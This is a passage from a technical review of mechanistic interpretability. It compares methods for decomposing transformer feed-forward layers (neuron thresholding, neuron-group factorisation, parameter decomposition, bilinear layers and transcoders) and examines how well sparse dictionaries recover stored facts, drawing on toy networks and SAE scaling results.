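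### The most active neurons

The simplest alternative requires no training. It keeps the *k* most active neurons on each token, ignores the rest, and treats every remaining neuron as a feature:

FF(x) ≈ Σ(i in the top k) aᵢ vᵢ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation and vᵢ its value, so the unit of memory is still the single neuron. Ye and colleagues keep ten neurons per token, while Shabalin and Piotrowski keep between 32 and 128, ranked by absolute activation. A fixed activation threshold would suit some layers badly, because the activation required to reach the top *k* grows about tenfold from the early to the late layers of Qwen3. Ye and colleagues also test a version that multiplies each activation by the length of the neuron's value before ranking, since a longer value adds more to the residual stream.

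In a gated layer, strong activations can be positive or negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski find the two about equally common. They count them as two separate units because they respond to different inputs. The reason lies in the formula for the activation, aᵢ = (x · gᵢ) Swish(x · kᵢ). Published models usually store kᵢ as a row of a matrix called W_gate, and gᵢ as a row of W_up. When x · kᵢ is large and positive, Swish hardly changes it, so:

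aᵢ ≈ (x · gᵢ)(x · kᵢ) = ¼ [x · (gᵢ + kᵢ)]² − ¼ [x · (gᵢ − kᵢ)]²

The activation is strongly positive when the input lies mostly along gᵢ + kᵢ, and strongly negative when it lies mostly along gᵢ − kᵢ. The neuron's two effective keys are therefore approximately W_up + W_gate and W_up − W_gate. (Shabalin and Piotrowski reach the same result through the gradient of the activation.) A neuron with g = (1,0) and k = (0,1) shows how this works, and where it stops working:

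| Input x | x · g | Swish(x · k) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 2.86 | 8.6 |
| (−3, 3) | −3 | 2.86 | −8.6 |
| (4.24, 0) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −0.14 | −0.4 |

All four inputs have about the same length. The first points along g + k, and the second points opposite to g − k. The third matches only one of the two lists and produces no output. The fourth points along g − k, but Swish suppresses it because x · k is negative, so the negative unit responds to only one of the two directions along this line. The approximation also requires the two dot products to be of similar size. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction.

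Thresholding discards much of the layer's output. With ten neurons per token, Ye and colleagues accounted for only 16% of the output's variance in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and 24% in one of Llama 3.1 8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski correct the thresholded output by multiplying it by a trained matrix M. In Gemma 3 4B, the corrected neurons preserve the model's predictions better than transcoders do, although they reconstruct the layer's output less well. Because M multiplies a weighted sum of the neurons' values vᵢ, each neuron keeps its key but its value becomes Mvᵢ, which is no longer the vector the model adds.

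Splitting neurons by sign does not help with a fact that several neurons share. In the three-subject layer, keeping two neurons reproduces every output, but each neuron still belongs to two subjects. Keeping only one loses half of what the layer recalls about each subject. The method has had some testing on facts, since the benchmark that Ye and colleagues used includes the RAVEL test, which checks whether one can change a single attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent.

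### Groups of neurons that are active together

If a fact belongs to a combination of neurons, one could look for the combinations directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, do this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They record the activations of all neurons in a layer on a set of tokens and arrange them in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices:

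A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, which is a weighted group of neurons. Y gives the strength of each feature on each token. Its entries cannot be negative, so features are only added, never subtracted. As with an SAE on neuron activations, a feature with column *z* adds Σⱼ zⱼvⱼ to the residual stream. The unit of memory is thus a pattern of activations with its output, much like the key-value pairs that Meng and colleagues assume.

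The algorithm starts from random matrices and improves them in turn. With Y fixed, the best Z has a direct formula, where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

With Z fixed, the algorithm multiplies every entry of Y by a nonnegative factor that reduces the error, so no entry can become negative. At each step, it keeps only the largest 1% of the entries in each column of Z, which leaves about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons in each feature in Llama 3.1 8B. This rule limits the number of neurons in a feature, rather than the number of features active on a token as an SAE does.

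That difference can decide whether a fact gets its own feature. For the three-subject layer, the columns of A are (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1). A factorisation with one feature per subject and a factorisation with one feature per neuron both reproduce A exactly. If a feature may contain two neurons, both solutions are allowed and have the same reconstruction error. If it may contain only one, only the solution with a feature per neuron remains. With that sparsity setting, the researcher would not find the subjects, although the layer is the same in both cases.

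Shafran and colleagues trained 100 to 400 features per layer on 200 sentences about 20 concepts. They then amplified one feature at a time while the model continued "I think that", and had GPT-4o-mini score the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. In every layer they tested, these features scored higher than those from published SAEs. The combined scores were still low, between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

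Shafran and colleagues found that the features for the seven days of the week in GPT-2 Large shared a core group of neurons, and that each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. If facts about cities are arranged in the same way, switching off a shared neuron would disturb facts about many cities at once, and the neurons specific to Paris would matter most for telling it apart from Rome.

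However, a weekday is a concept, and the experiment involves no relation between a subject and an object. Individual facts would also require far more than 400 features. Shafran and colleagues leave open whether the method works with thousands of features, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes systematic large-scale comparisons with SAEs as limited.

### Splitting the weights

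Some methods split a network's weights, which, unlike neuron activations, don't depend on the text researchers choose. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into components that add up to the original network, with only a few needed on any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, adds up the *k* most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the model's output without the rest. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaces this selection of a fixed number of components with learned estimates of importance and random removals. Its successor, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), scales the approach to a small language model.

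Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W = Σ꜀ w꜀r꜀ᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of its input with r꜀ and outputs that multiple of w꜀. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. For the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, the sum has the same form as the associative memory of Meng and colleagues, which also adds one rank-one matrix per stored pair. A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a further criterion to choose among them.

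That criterion is whether one can remove subcomponents without changing the model's predictions. For every token, an auxiliary network estimates the importance of each subcomponent as a number between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a factor anywhere between its importance and 1, and the model should still make the same predictions. Unimportant subcomponents must therefore be removable in any combination. If two subcomponents cancelled each other out, one could remove both without changing the output, but not either one alone, so both would count as important. Trying every combination would take too long, so training uses random factors together with factors that an optimiser chooses to change the predictions as much as possible. Further penalties favour subcomponents that are important on few tokens.

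The output matrix of the three-subject layer has a decomposition that meets this standard:

| Subcomponent | Reads from the neurons | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| A | (½, ½, −½) | (1, 1, 0) |
| B | (−½, ½, ½) | (0, 1, 1) |
| C | (½, −½, ½) | (1, 0, 1) |

The three subcomponents add up exactly to the original matrix. For subject A, whose activations are (1,1,0), subcomponent A returns the whole output and the other two return zero, so removing either or both of those two does not change the output. The fact about A therefore has its own subcomponent, although no single neuron is dedicated to it. A decomposition by neuron would need two subcomponents per subject.

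The earlier transcoder also had one feature per subject, but it gave the wrong output for the input (1,−1,0). In the decomposition, the neurons' activations on that input are (1,0,0), and the three subcomponents contribute ½(1,1,0), −½(0,1,1) and ½(1,0,1). These add up to (1,0,0), which matches the layer's output. The decomposition gives the correct output because it keeps the layer's neurons, but this also means it explains only part of the recall. The layer's first matrix has separate subcomponents, and the decomposition doesn't show how the neurons' nonlinearity combines them.

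Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Training left about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 mattered on each token. With only the important ones switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model had reached such losses after about 8–12% of its training compute. Removing the unimportant subcomponents in any combination also preserves the model's predictions only approximately. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the predictions differed from the original by a KL divergence (a measure of the distance between probability distributions) of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2.

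When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of active features grew roughly in line with dictionary size. Larger dictionaries tend to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A feature for "Paris is in France" might therefore appear only because the dictionary was large enough to give common sentences their own features. A subcomponent for that fact would be better evidence that the layer stores it separately.

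Nobody has yet shown such a subcomponent. The case studies by Bushnaq and colleagues cover attention, pronouns, closing brackets and emoticons. In the emoticon study, they edited the model much as ROME does, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model completes emoticons with "o". A conventional method that trained a small change to the same matrix on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have only a few subcomponents for them, and this may well not be true of facts.

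### Layers without a nonlinearity

What makes the weights of an ordinary layer hard to read is the nonlinear function between the two matrices. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) proposes layers that do without it. A bilinear layer is a gated layer with Swish removed:

FF(x) = Σᵢ (x · gᵢ)(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

This product is exact in a bilinear layer, whereas in a gated layer it was only an approximation for strongly active neurons. Removing Swish seems to hurt performance very little. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) report that bilinear models reach the same loss as gated ones when trained for the same time, and a marginally higher loss when trained on the same amount of data.

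Their method, which *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) introduced in an earlier form, starts from a value and works back to its keys. Suppose *u* is an output direction of interest, such as one that makes "France" more likely. The layer's output along *u* is then:

u · FF(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = ½ Σᵢ (u · vᵢ)(gᵢkᵢᵀ + kᵢgᵢᵀ)

Q lists how strongly each pair of input numbers acts together on *u*. Because Q is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors qⱼ with real eigenvalues λⱼ, and the same output becomes:

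u · FF(x) = Σⱼ λⱼ (qⱼ · x)²

Each eigenvector works as a key for the chosen value, and one can compute all of them without running the model on any text. For a single neuron with g = (1,0), k = (0,1) and a value of length one, setting *u* equal to that value gives eigenvectors along (1,1) and (1,−1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The eigenvectors again lie along the sum and the difference of the neuron's two lists, g and k.

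Pearce and colleagues applied this to a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One SAE feature of a layer's output was active on words such as "not" and made positive words more likely. The weights explained this behavior, because the feature's strongest inputs were pairs of a negation and a feature that would otherwise have promoted negative words, and neither had much effect alone. Two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature was active. Across three models, two eigenvectors predicted most output features with a correlation above 0.75 on the tokens where those features were active.

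In principle, the same analysis could be applied to a fact, since Q could show whether a subject and a relation together promote an object. Pearce and colleagues did not try this in their language experiments, which concern negation and SAE features in general. It would face three obstacles. In deeper models, they take the direction *u* from an SAE, so the method still depends on text. Eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, while the inputs for Paris, Lyon and Marseille presumably overlap, so one eigenvector for "France" might mix several cities. Finally, the method cannot be applied directly to most current models, because their layers are not bilinear.

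The table compares these methods with transcoders:

| Method | What it splits | What it must be trained on | Can it misstate the layer's computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded neurons | The layer's sum over neurons | Nothing, unless one adds a correction matrix | It uses real neurons but omits weak activations, which may matter together |
| Semi-nonnegative factorisation | Neuron activations | Activations from a sample of text | Yes, because the grouping depends on the sample and the sparsity setting |
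| Parameter decomposition | Weight matrices | Text, with the whole model running | Yes, if it wrongly treats a subcomponent as unimportant, although the parts add up to the true weights |
| Bilinear layers | Weights, for one output direction at a time | Nothing for the split itself, but the model needs bilinear layers | Not if one keeps every eigenvector; a shortened list is approximate |
| Transcoder | The mapping from input to output | The layer's inputs and outputs on a large amount of text | Yes, because it can reach the same outputs by different steps |

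## Evidence from networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers have no list of the correct features for a real language model, so they cannot directly check whether a dictionary has found them. They can check this for a network whose parts they know, either because they chose its weights or because its design makes the parts visible. They train an SAE or transcoder on this network in the usual way and compare the learned features with the true parts.

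The simplest version of this test uses artificial activations instead of a network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each activation vector. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, each with the correct width and a target L0 of 20. When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three kinds recovered almost none. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, yet matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (identical directions would score 1).

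In real text, some concepts are far more common than others. Korznikov and colleagues imitated this by giving the directions frequencies between about 1 in 16 and 1 in 316,000. All four SAEs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%. The recovered directions were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. A fact about a small town would presumably be among the rare ones, so an SAE could miss it even if the model had a separate direction for it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger benchmark of the same type, also measures the share of an SAE's features that match different true directions, which would be low if many features duplicated a few common directions.

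### The absolute-value layer

Artificial vectors can test an SAE but not a transcoder, which needs a layer to imitate. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, chose a layer that returns the absolute value of every number in its input. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder for this layer should have one feature for the positive side of each number and one for the negative side. Olah trained it on inputs whose numbers were either zero or random values between −1 and 1. The sparsity penalty levelled off for large activations, so it came closer to counting active features. The transcoder learned almost exactly the expected features.

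Olah then made one input much more common than the others. In 5% of the training data, the input was p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now gained an additional feature, which contributes:

p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

The transcoder has a feature that responds to the input p and writes p, which Olah calls a datapoint feature. The layer has no such feature, because it handles the three numbers in p with three separate neurons, as it would for any other input. The transcoder also rotated its ordinary features for those numbers so that they are inactive on p.

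Datapoint features of this kind form only when an input is repeated and the penalty favours sparsity. The datapoint feature reduces the number of active features needed for the repeated input p from three to one, which lowers the transcoder's penalty each time p appears. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed.

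The transcoder's output is correct on p itself but can differ from the layer's when the input changes slightly. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, so that the datapoint feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on p. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer returns 1.1, 1 and 1 for the first three numbers. The datapoint feature's activation rises to 1.1, but it writes 1.1 to all three. The feature makes all three outputs depend on all three inputs, while each output of the layer depends only on its own input.

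### Matching the Jacobian

The matrix that lists how strongly each output number responds to each input number is called the Jacobian. At p, the first three rows and columns of the layer's Jacobian have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the datapoint feature contributes ones everywhere. Olah therefore proposes adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's loss. Computing full Jacobians for every token would be very expensive, but there is a shortcut:

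‖J(layer) − J(TC)‖² = average over v of ‖J(layer)v − J(TC)v‖²

Here v is a vector of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The products with v take little computation, and the average over many random vectors equals the full sum of squared differences. In the absolute-value example, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three numbers remained slightly rotated.

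A transcoder could reduce the penalty without learning the right mechanism. It could use features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active and so add little to the sparsity loss but still contribute steep slopes to the Jacobian. Olah also doubts that a transcoder should match a real model's Jacobian perfectly. If a feature is spread over ten neurons shared with other features, the layer's Jacobian contains one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones from the neurons' other uses. A transcoder that copied all ten responses would reproduce the superposition it was supposed to remove.

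Olah describes this work as preliminary and says it deserves low confidence. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians in Gemma 3 without training on them. They found that transcoder features that do not resemble single neurons explained little of the match.

### Whose memory is it?

A datapoint feature can also be correct. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to compress vectors of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, into two numbers and then rebuild them. With few training examples, the networks gave every example its own direction, evenly spaced like the corners of a polygon. With many examples, they represented five of the underlying features instead. In a follow-up experiment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network memorised that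 example in place of one of the five features, so a transcoder with a feature for it would have described the network accurately.

The same ambiguity arises with facts. "Paris" and "France" often occur together in the training text of both the model and the transcoder. Suppose the transcoder has a feature that is active on "Paris" and makes "France" more likely. The layer may treat this fact as one unit. Or it may instead combine neurons for "European capital" and "French", while the transcoder learns a single feature for the combination because it is so common. Reading the texts that activate the feature would not distinguish these cases.

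If Olah's result carries over, the risk is greatest for very common facts and very sparse transcoders. Researchers often use famous facts as examples, so this could affect much of the evidence. One way to check is to perturb the layer's input, as Ameisen and colleagues do to test mechanistic faithfulness.

### A language model with known neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, repeated the comparison in a language model. They trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute on any token, so the layer's output is the sum of eight known value vectors, weighted by the neurons' activations. The model predicts text about as well as an ordinary one with 1,024 neurons per layer.

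Its neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would be active on new texts. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, both with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each neuron's value, they looked for the most similar feature vector and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for the keys, which only the transcoder tries to learn:

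| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Similarity to the neurons' values | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Similarity to the neurons' keys | 0.564 | – |

The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its similarity to the true values was 52.6% higher. It also did better in every other configuration tested, including those with 4 or 16 active features and those with two other sparsity methods.

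A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder's features are far from copies of the neurons. The match is still clearly better than chance, since the best match among 8,192 random directions in this space would average roughly 0.24. The features differ this much from the neurons even though the error was only 1% and the conditions were nearly ideal. The transcoder had the correct width and sparsity, and it could have reproduced the layer exactly by copying the neurons' weights. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show whether the transcoder recovered some neurons well and missed others or recovered all of them partially.

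The SAE could also have used the true values as its decoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues think it failed because an SAE can rebuild outputs from convenient directions that the layer doesn't use, whereas a transcoder must reproduce how the output depends on the input. Another reason may be that the SAE must infer from 256 numbers, in a single step, which eight of 8,192 neurons were active, while the transcoder can work this out from the input, as the layer does.

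In another experiment, they trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. About 20 neurons in the new layer received 80% of each sparse neuron's weight, and each of these drew on about 150 sparse neurons. One neuron in the new layer combined four unrelated roles, including predicting body parts after "own" and verbs after "they". Such mixing is expected under the superposition hypothesis.

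The imitation would be a more realistic test for transcoders, because its neurons are polysemantic but researchers know which sparse neurons it was trained to imitate. Korznikov and colleagues did not train a transcoder on it. They note that the model is too small to learn facts about the world, so the experiment cannot show how well transcoders recover them.

### Several steps turned into one

An ordinary transcoder's method can differ only to a limited extent from the model's. Olah compares it to a sorting algorithm whose memory must match another algorithm's after every step, which probably forces the two to work the same way. A cross-layer transcoder's method can differ more because its features can write directly to later layers.

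Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a network for which they had set all the weights by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either true (1) or false (−1), and computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

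g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 and f is 0. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The answer i is 1 only if the two values in each pair differ. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight features each respond to a different one of the four inputs for which i is 1, and write the answer directly to the second layer's output. For example, a feature with the activation ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) would respond to only one of these inputs. When each layer had its own transcoder, the second layer's transcoder read the intermediate results e to h, as the network does.

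The cross-layer transcoder therefore matches the network's state after every layer but misrepresents how the network computes it. For example, when a and c are true and b and d are false, setting e to zero between the layers changes the network's output from 1 to 0. The cross-layer transcoder has no path from e to the output, so a researcher relying on it would expect no change.

Lange and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty. Once a feature is active, writing to further layers adds little or nothing to the penalty. In versions where the penalty depends on the combined length of the decoder vectors, a feature that writes a vector of length one to each of nine layers has a combined length of three. Nine separate features, each writing to one layer, would incur three times the penalty. Penalising each layer's decoder vector separately would remove this advantage, but they had not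 yet tested that.

The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders used similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two types also led to sharply different accounts of how the model completes a memorised software licence. The cross-layer transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base show a weaker version of the GPT-2 pattern. The third layer has 13.8 active features on average, nearly as many as the middle layers, although it is much easier to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues also find that features from earlier layers help reconstruct the outputs of the last layers.

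This matters for facts because recalling them seems to involve several layers. A single cross-layer feature is a fair description if each layer adds part of the same information about Paris, but not if a later layer depends on an intermediate result from an earlier one. A cross-layer transcoder could describe both cases in the same way. Blocking the earlier layer's contribution before it reaches the later layer would help distinguish the two cases.

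### Layers built to hold facts

None of these networks stores facts such as which country a city is in. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build layers that store such facts by calculating weights for a given list. Each fact links a subject vector to an object vector. They count the list as stored if, for every subject, the layer's output has a larger dot product with the correct object vector than with any other. This is easier than exact recall because the output does not have to equal the object vector.

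A counting argument gives the minimum number of parameters needed to store *F* facts, each pairing a different subject with one of *V* possible objects. There are *V*^*F* ways to assign objects to the subjects, so specifying one takes *F* log₂ *V* bits, or about 20 bits per fact when *V* is a million. If every parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to *F* log *V*. Using one neuron per fact requires about *dF* parameters, where *d* is the length of the input vector, which is thousands of parameters per fact in a typical model.

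Dugan and colleagues cite several studies in which trained language models stored facts at the efficient rate. If that is right, models cannot give most facts their own neuron, although a few facts might still have one.

Their construction first turns the subject into a short code, whose length grows only with log V, and then expands the code into an output. The weights for the code come from solving a system of equations that covers all facts at once. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use a simpler method, which also shows how the facts share neurons. They choose the neurons' input weights at random and write down the values directly:

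value of neuron r = Σᵢ φᵣ(sᵢ) oᵢ

Here sᵢ and oᵢ are the subject and object of fact *i*, and φᵣ(sᵢ) is the activation of neuron *r* on that subject. Every neuron's value is a weighted sum of the objects of all facts. This is the linear associative memory that Meng and colleagues assume, with the list of neuron activations as the key. For an input *x*, the layer returns:

output = Σᵢ S(sᵢ, x) oᵢ, where S(sᵢ, x) = Σᵣ φᵣ(sᵢ) φᵣ(x)

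S measures how similar the input is to each stored subject. If *x* is the vector for Paris, the term for Paris is large, and the terms for other subjects are small but not zero. These small terms add up to interference, which Garcia and colleagues call cross-talk. With *m* neurons and randomly spread vectors, the interference grows in proportion to √(F log F / md). The layer can therefore distinguish its facts as long as it has enough parameters relative to F log F.

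*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives the exact limit for a single square matrix with *d* rows, which can store at most *p* associations, where p log p = d²/2. If the logarithm is natural, a matrix with 1,000 rows could hold about 46,000 facts, far more than its number of dimensions, using about 21 parameters per fact.

| Method | Parameters for F facts |
|---|---|
| One neuron per fact | About dF |
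| Theoretical minimum | Proportional to F log F |
| Dugan and colleagues, with well-separated objects | Proportional to F log F |
| Garcia and colleagues, with randomly spread vectors | Proportional to F log F |
| Single square matrix at its limit | 2F log F |

Layers trained in the ordinary way still need fewer parameters than these constructions by a constant factor. A trained layer needs about 20 times fewer than Dugan and colleagues' first construction and 6 to 10 times fewer than Garcia and colleagues' best version. These formulas therefore describe well how capacity grows, but trained layers may arrange their facts differently.

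### Can a dictionary separate efficiently stored facts?

Efficient storage does not rule out sparse features. In the construction by Garcia and colleagues, no neuron is dedicated to a single fact, but the formula for the output has one term for each fact. For a fact about Paris, a transcoder could have a feature that reads the direction for Paris and writes the fact's object, with a threshold that suppresses the small responses to other subjects. The transcoder would need many more parameters than the layer, because each feature has its own encoder and decoder directions. It would also leave out the cross-talk between facts, so it would describe the stored facts more accurately than it describes the layer's computation.

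A formula with one term per fact is weak evidence about what a layer stores. Garcia and colleagues prove that one can rewrite any feed-forward layer as a sum over examples, as long as the neurons' activations on those examples vary in every direction. The examples need not be facts that the layer stores, and a random collection of sentences would usually work.

The width of the dictionary sets another limit. If a layer with 100 million parameters stored facts as densely as the square matrix, it could hold around three million facts. The published transcoders for Qwen3 have 163,840 features per layer, so most of these facts could not have their own feature even if training worked perfectly. Three million is a rough upper estimate, since real layers do much besides storing facts. Some features could also serve many facts, such as one that writes "France" for every French city.

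No one seems to have published a test of whether SAEs or transcoders can recover the facts in such a layer. Neither Dugan and colleagues nor Garcia and colleagues report one. The test would be fairly simple, because the researcher knows every subject and object and can add facts until they outnumber the neurons and then the features. The researcher could also repeat some facts more often than others, to see whether the transcoder finds the rare ones and whether it gives the common ones features that are too specific.

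### From small networks to trained models

These small networks do not show how often a dictionary with low error misdescribes a language model. Olah's repeated input made up 5% of the training data, far more than any one sentence about Paris would. But a language model's transcoder has many more spare features, so it could memorise much rarer inputs. Lange and colleagues note that their network has only 16 possible inputs, which means a lookup table needs unusually few features. In Gemma, they had no known mechanism to compare with, so the cross-layer transcoder may even have been right and the ordinary ones wrong.

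Layers built to hold facts differ from trained ones in other ways. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues removed the residual connections from a one-layer transformer and froze parts of its attention mechanism to make it read facts from such a layer. Otherwise, the transformer could bypass the layer or store the facts elsewhere. The researchers could then replace the whole layer with one holding different facts, and the loss on unrelated tokens rose by less than 3%. In an ordinary model, a fact may be spread over several layers, and its subject shares properties with many other subjects.

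A larger Sparse Transformer could help close this gap, since it could learn real facts while its neurons remained known. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many total neurons to keep the same loss. But they measured this on children's stories, and a model that has to remember millions of facts may need many more.

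## Evidence from counting which facts and concepts have a feature

Researchers can also test a dictionary by asking the language model what it knows and then looking for matching features. If the model can name every London borough, for example, they can check whether the dictionary has a feature for each one. Such counts show that a concept's chance of having a feature depends strongly on how often it occurs in text. They show less about facts, because they mostly cover people, places and other things rather than what the model knows about them.

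### London boroughs and chemical elements

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made such a count for Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream in the middle of the model. Because the SAEs were not trained on the output of a single feed-forward layer, even a perfect count would not show what any particular feed-forward layer stores.

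To test whether a concept had a feature, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept as the most important part. An explanation that described mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would have barely counted, and one that described only such physicists in general would not have counted.

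The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. There was a similar gap for chemical elements. Elements that were common in the training text almost always had a feature, and those that were rare in it did not.

Templeton and colleagues then measured this relationship for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each group. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live features. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead and about 12 million were live, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. The frequencies are approximate because they come from word searches, which count the verb "lead" as well as the element.

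Anthropic had trained the model and the SAEs on similar text, so a rare concept might lack a feature either because the SAE seldom saw it or because the model never learned it well. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) provide evidence in *Decoding Dark Matter* that the SAE's own training matters. They further trained two copies of an SAE for Google's Gemma 2B, one on text related to physics and one on general web text, keeping the language model and the number of features the same. In the physics copy, many more of the rare words in physics papers were among the ten words that some feature raises most than in the other copy.

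A feature can also be less specific than its name implies. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates it is unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues did find weak activations on other landmarks, but nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and these have the most influence on what the model does.

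### A fact seen once in a billion tokens

Suppose a feature represents only which country a small village is in, and is relevant to one token in a billion. If the 1/N rule continues to hold, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have an even chance of including this one. If 65% of features die during training, as in the largest run, the dictionary has to start with nearly three billion.

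In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the encoder and decoder directions of a billion features contain about 8 trillion numbers for a single layer. Templeton and colleagues also expect training data to grow in proportion to the number of features, if an SAE has to see each concept a fixed number of times. Going from 12 million live features to a billion is an 83-fold increase. Since the computation required depends on the number of features times the amount of data, it would rise about 7,000-fold.

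A feature for the village itself requires a smaller dictionary than a feature for the fact about its country. If text mentions the village 20 times per billion tokens and only one of those mentions concerns its country, a dictionary needs about 50 million live features to include one for the village. By the same rule, the transcoders for Qwen3, with 163,840 features per layer, would cover concepts as rare as about one in 160,000 tokens. This estimate is rough because the rule comes from another kind of dictionary and another model.

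In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah points out that the largest SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah assumes at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features. Olah compares the missing features to dark matter and thinks researchers may never be able to extract the rarest ones without a major advance.

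### Why training favours common concepts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive this preference from the SAE's loss. Suppose concept *i* is present on a share pᵢ of all tokens and has its own direction of length one, perpendicular to the others. Without a feature for it, the squared error is 1 whenever the concept is present. With a feature, the error is zero but the sparsity penalty adds λ. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by:

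pᵢ(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.1, a feature for a concept that appears on one token in a thousand lowers the loss by 0.0009, and a feature for a concept that appears on one token in a billion lowers it by a millionth of that. The best dictionary with N features covers the N most common concepts. If the N-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/N (Zipf's law), this would also explain the threshold in Claude's SAEs, though Templeton and colleagues suggest the connection only tentatively.

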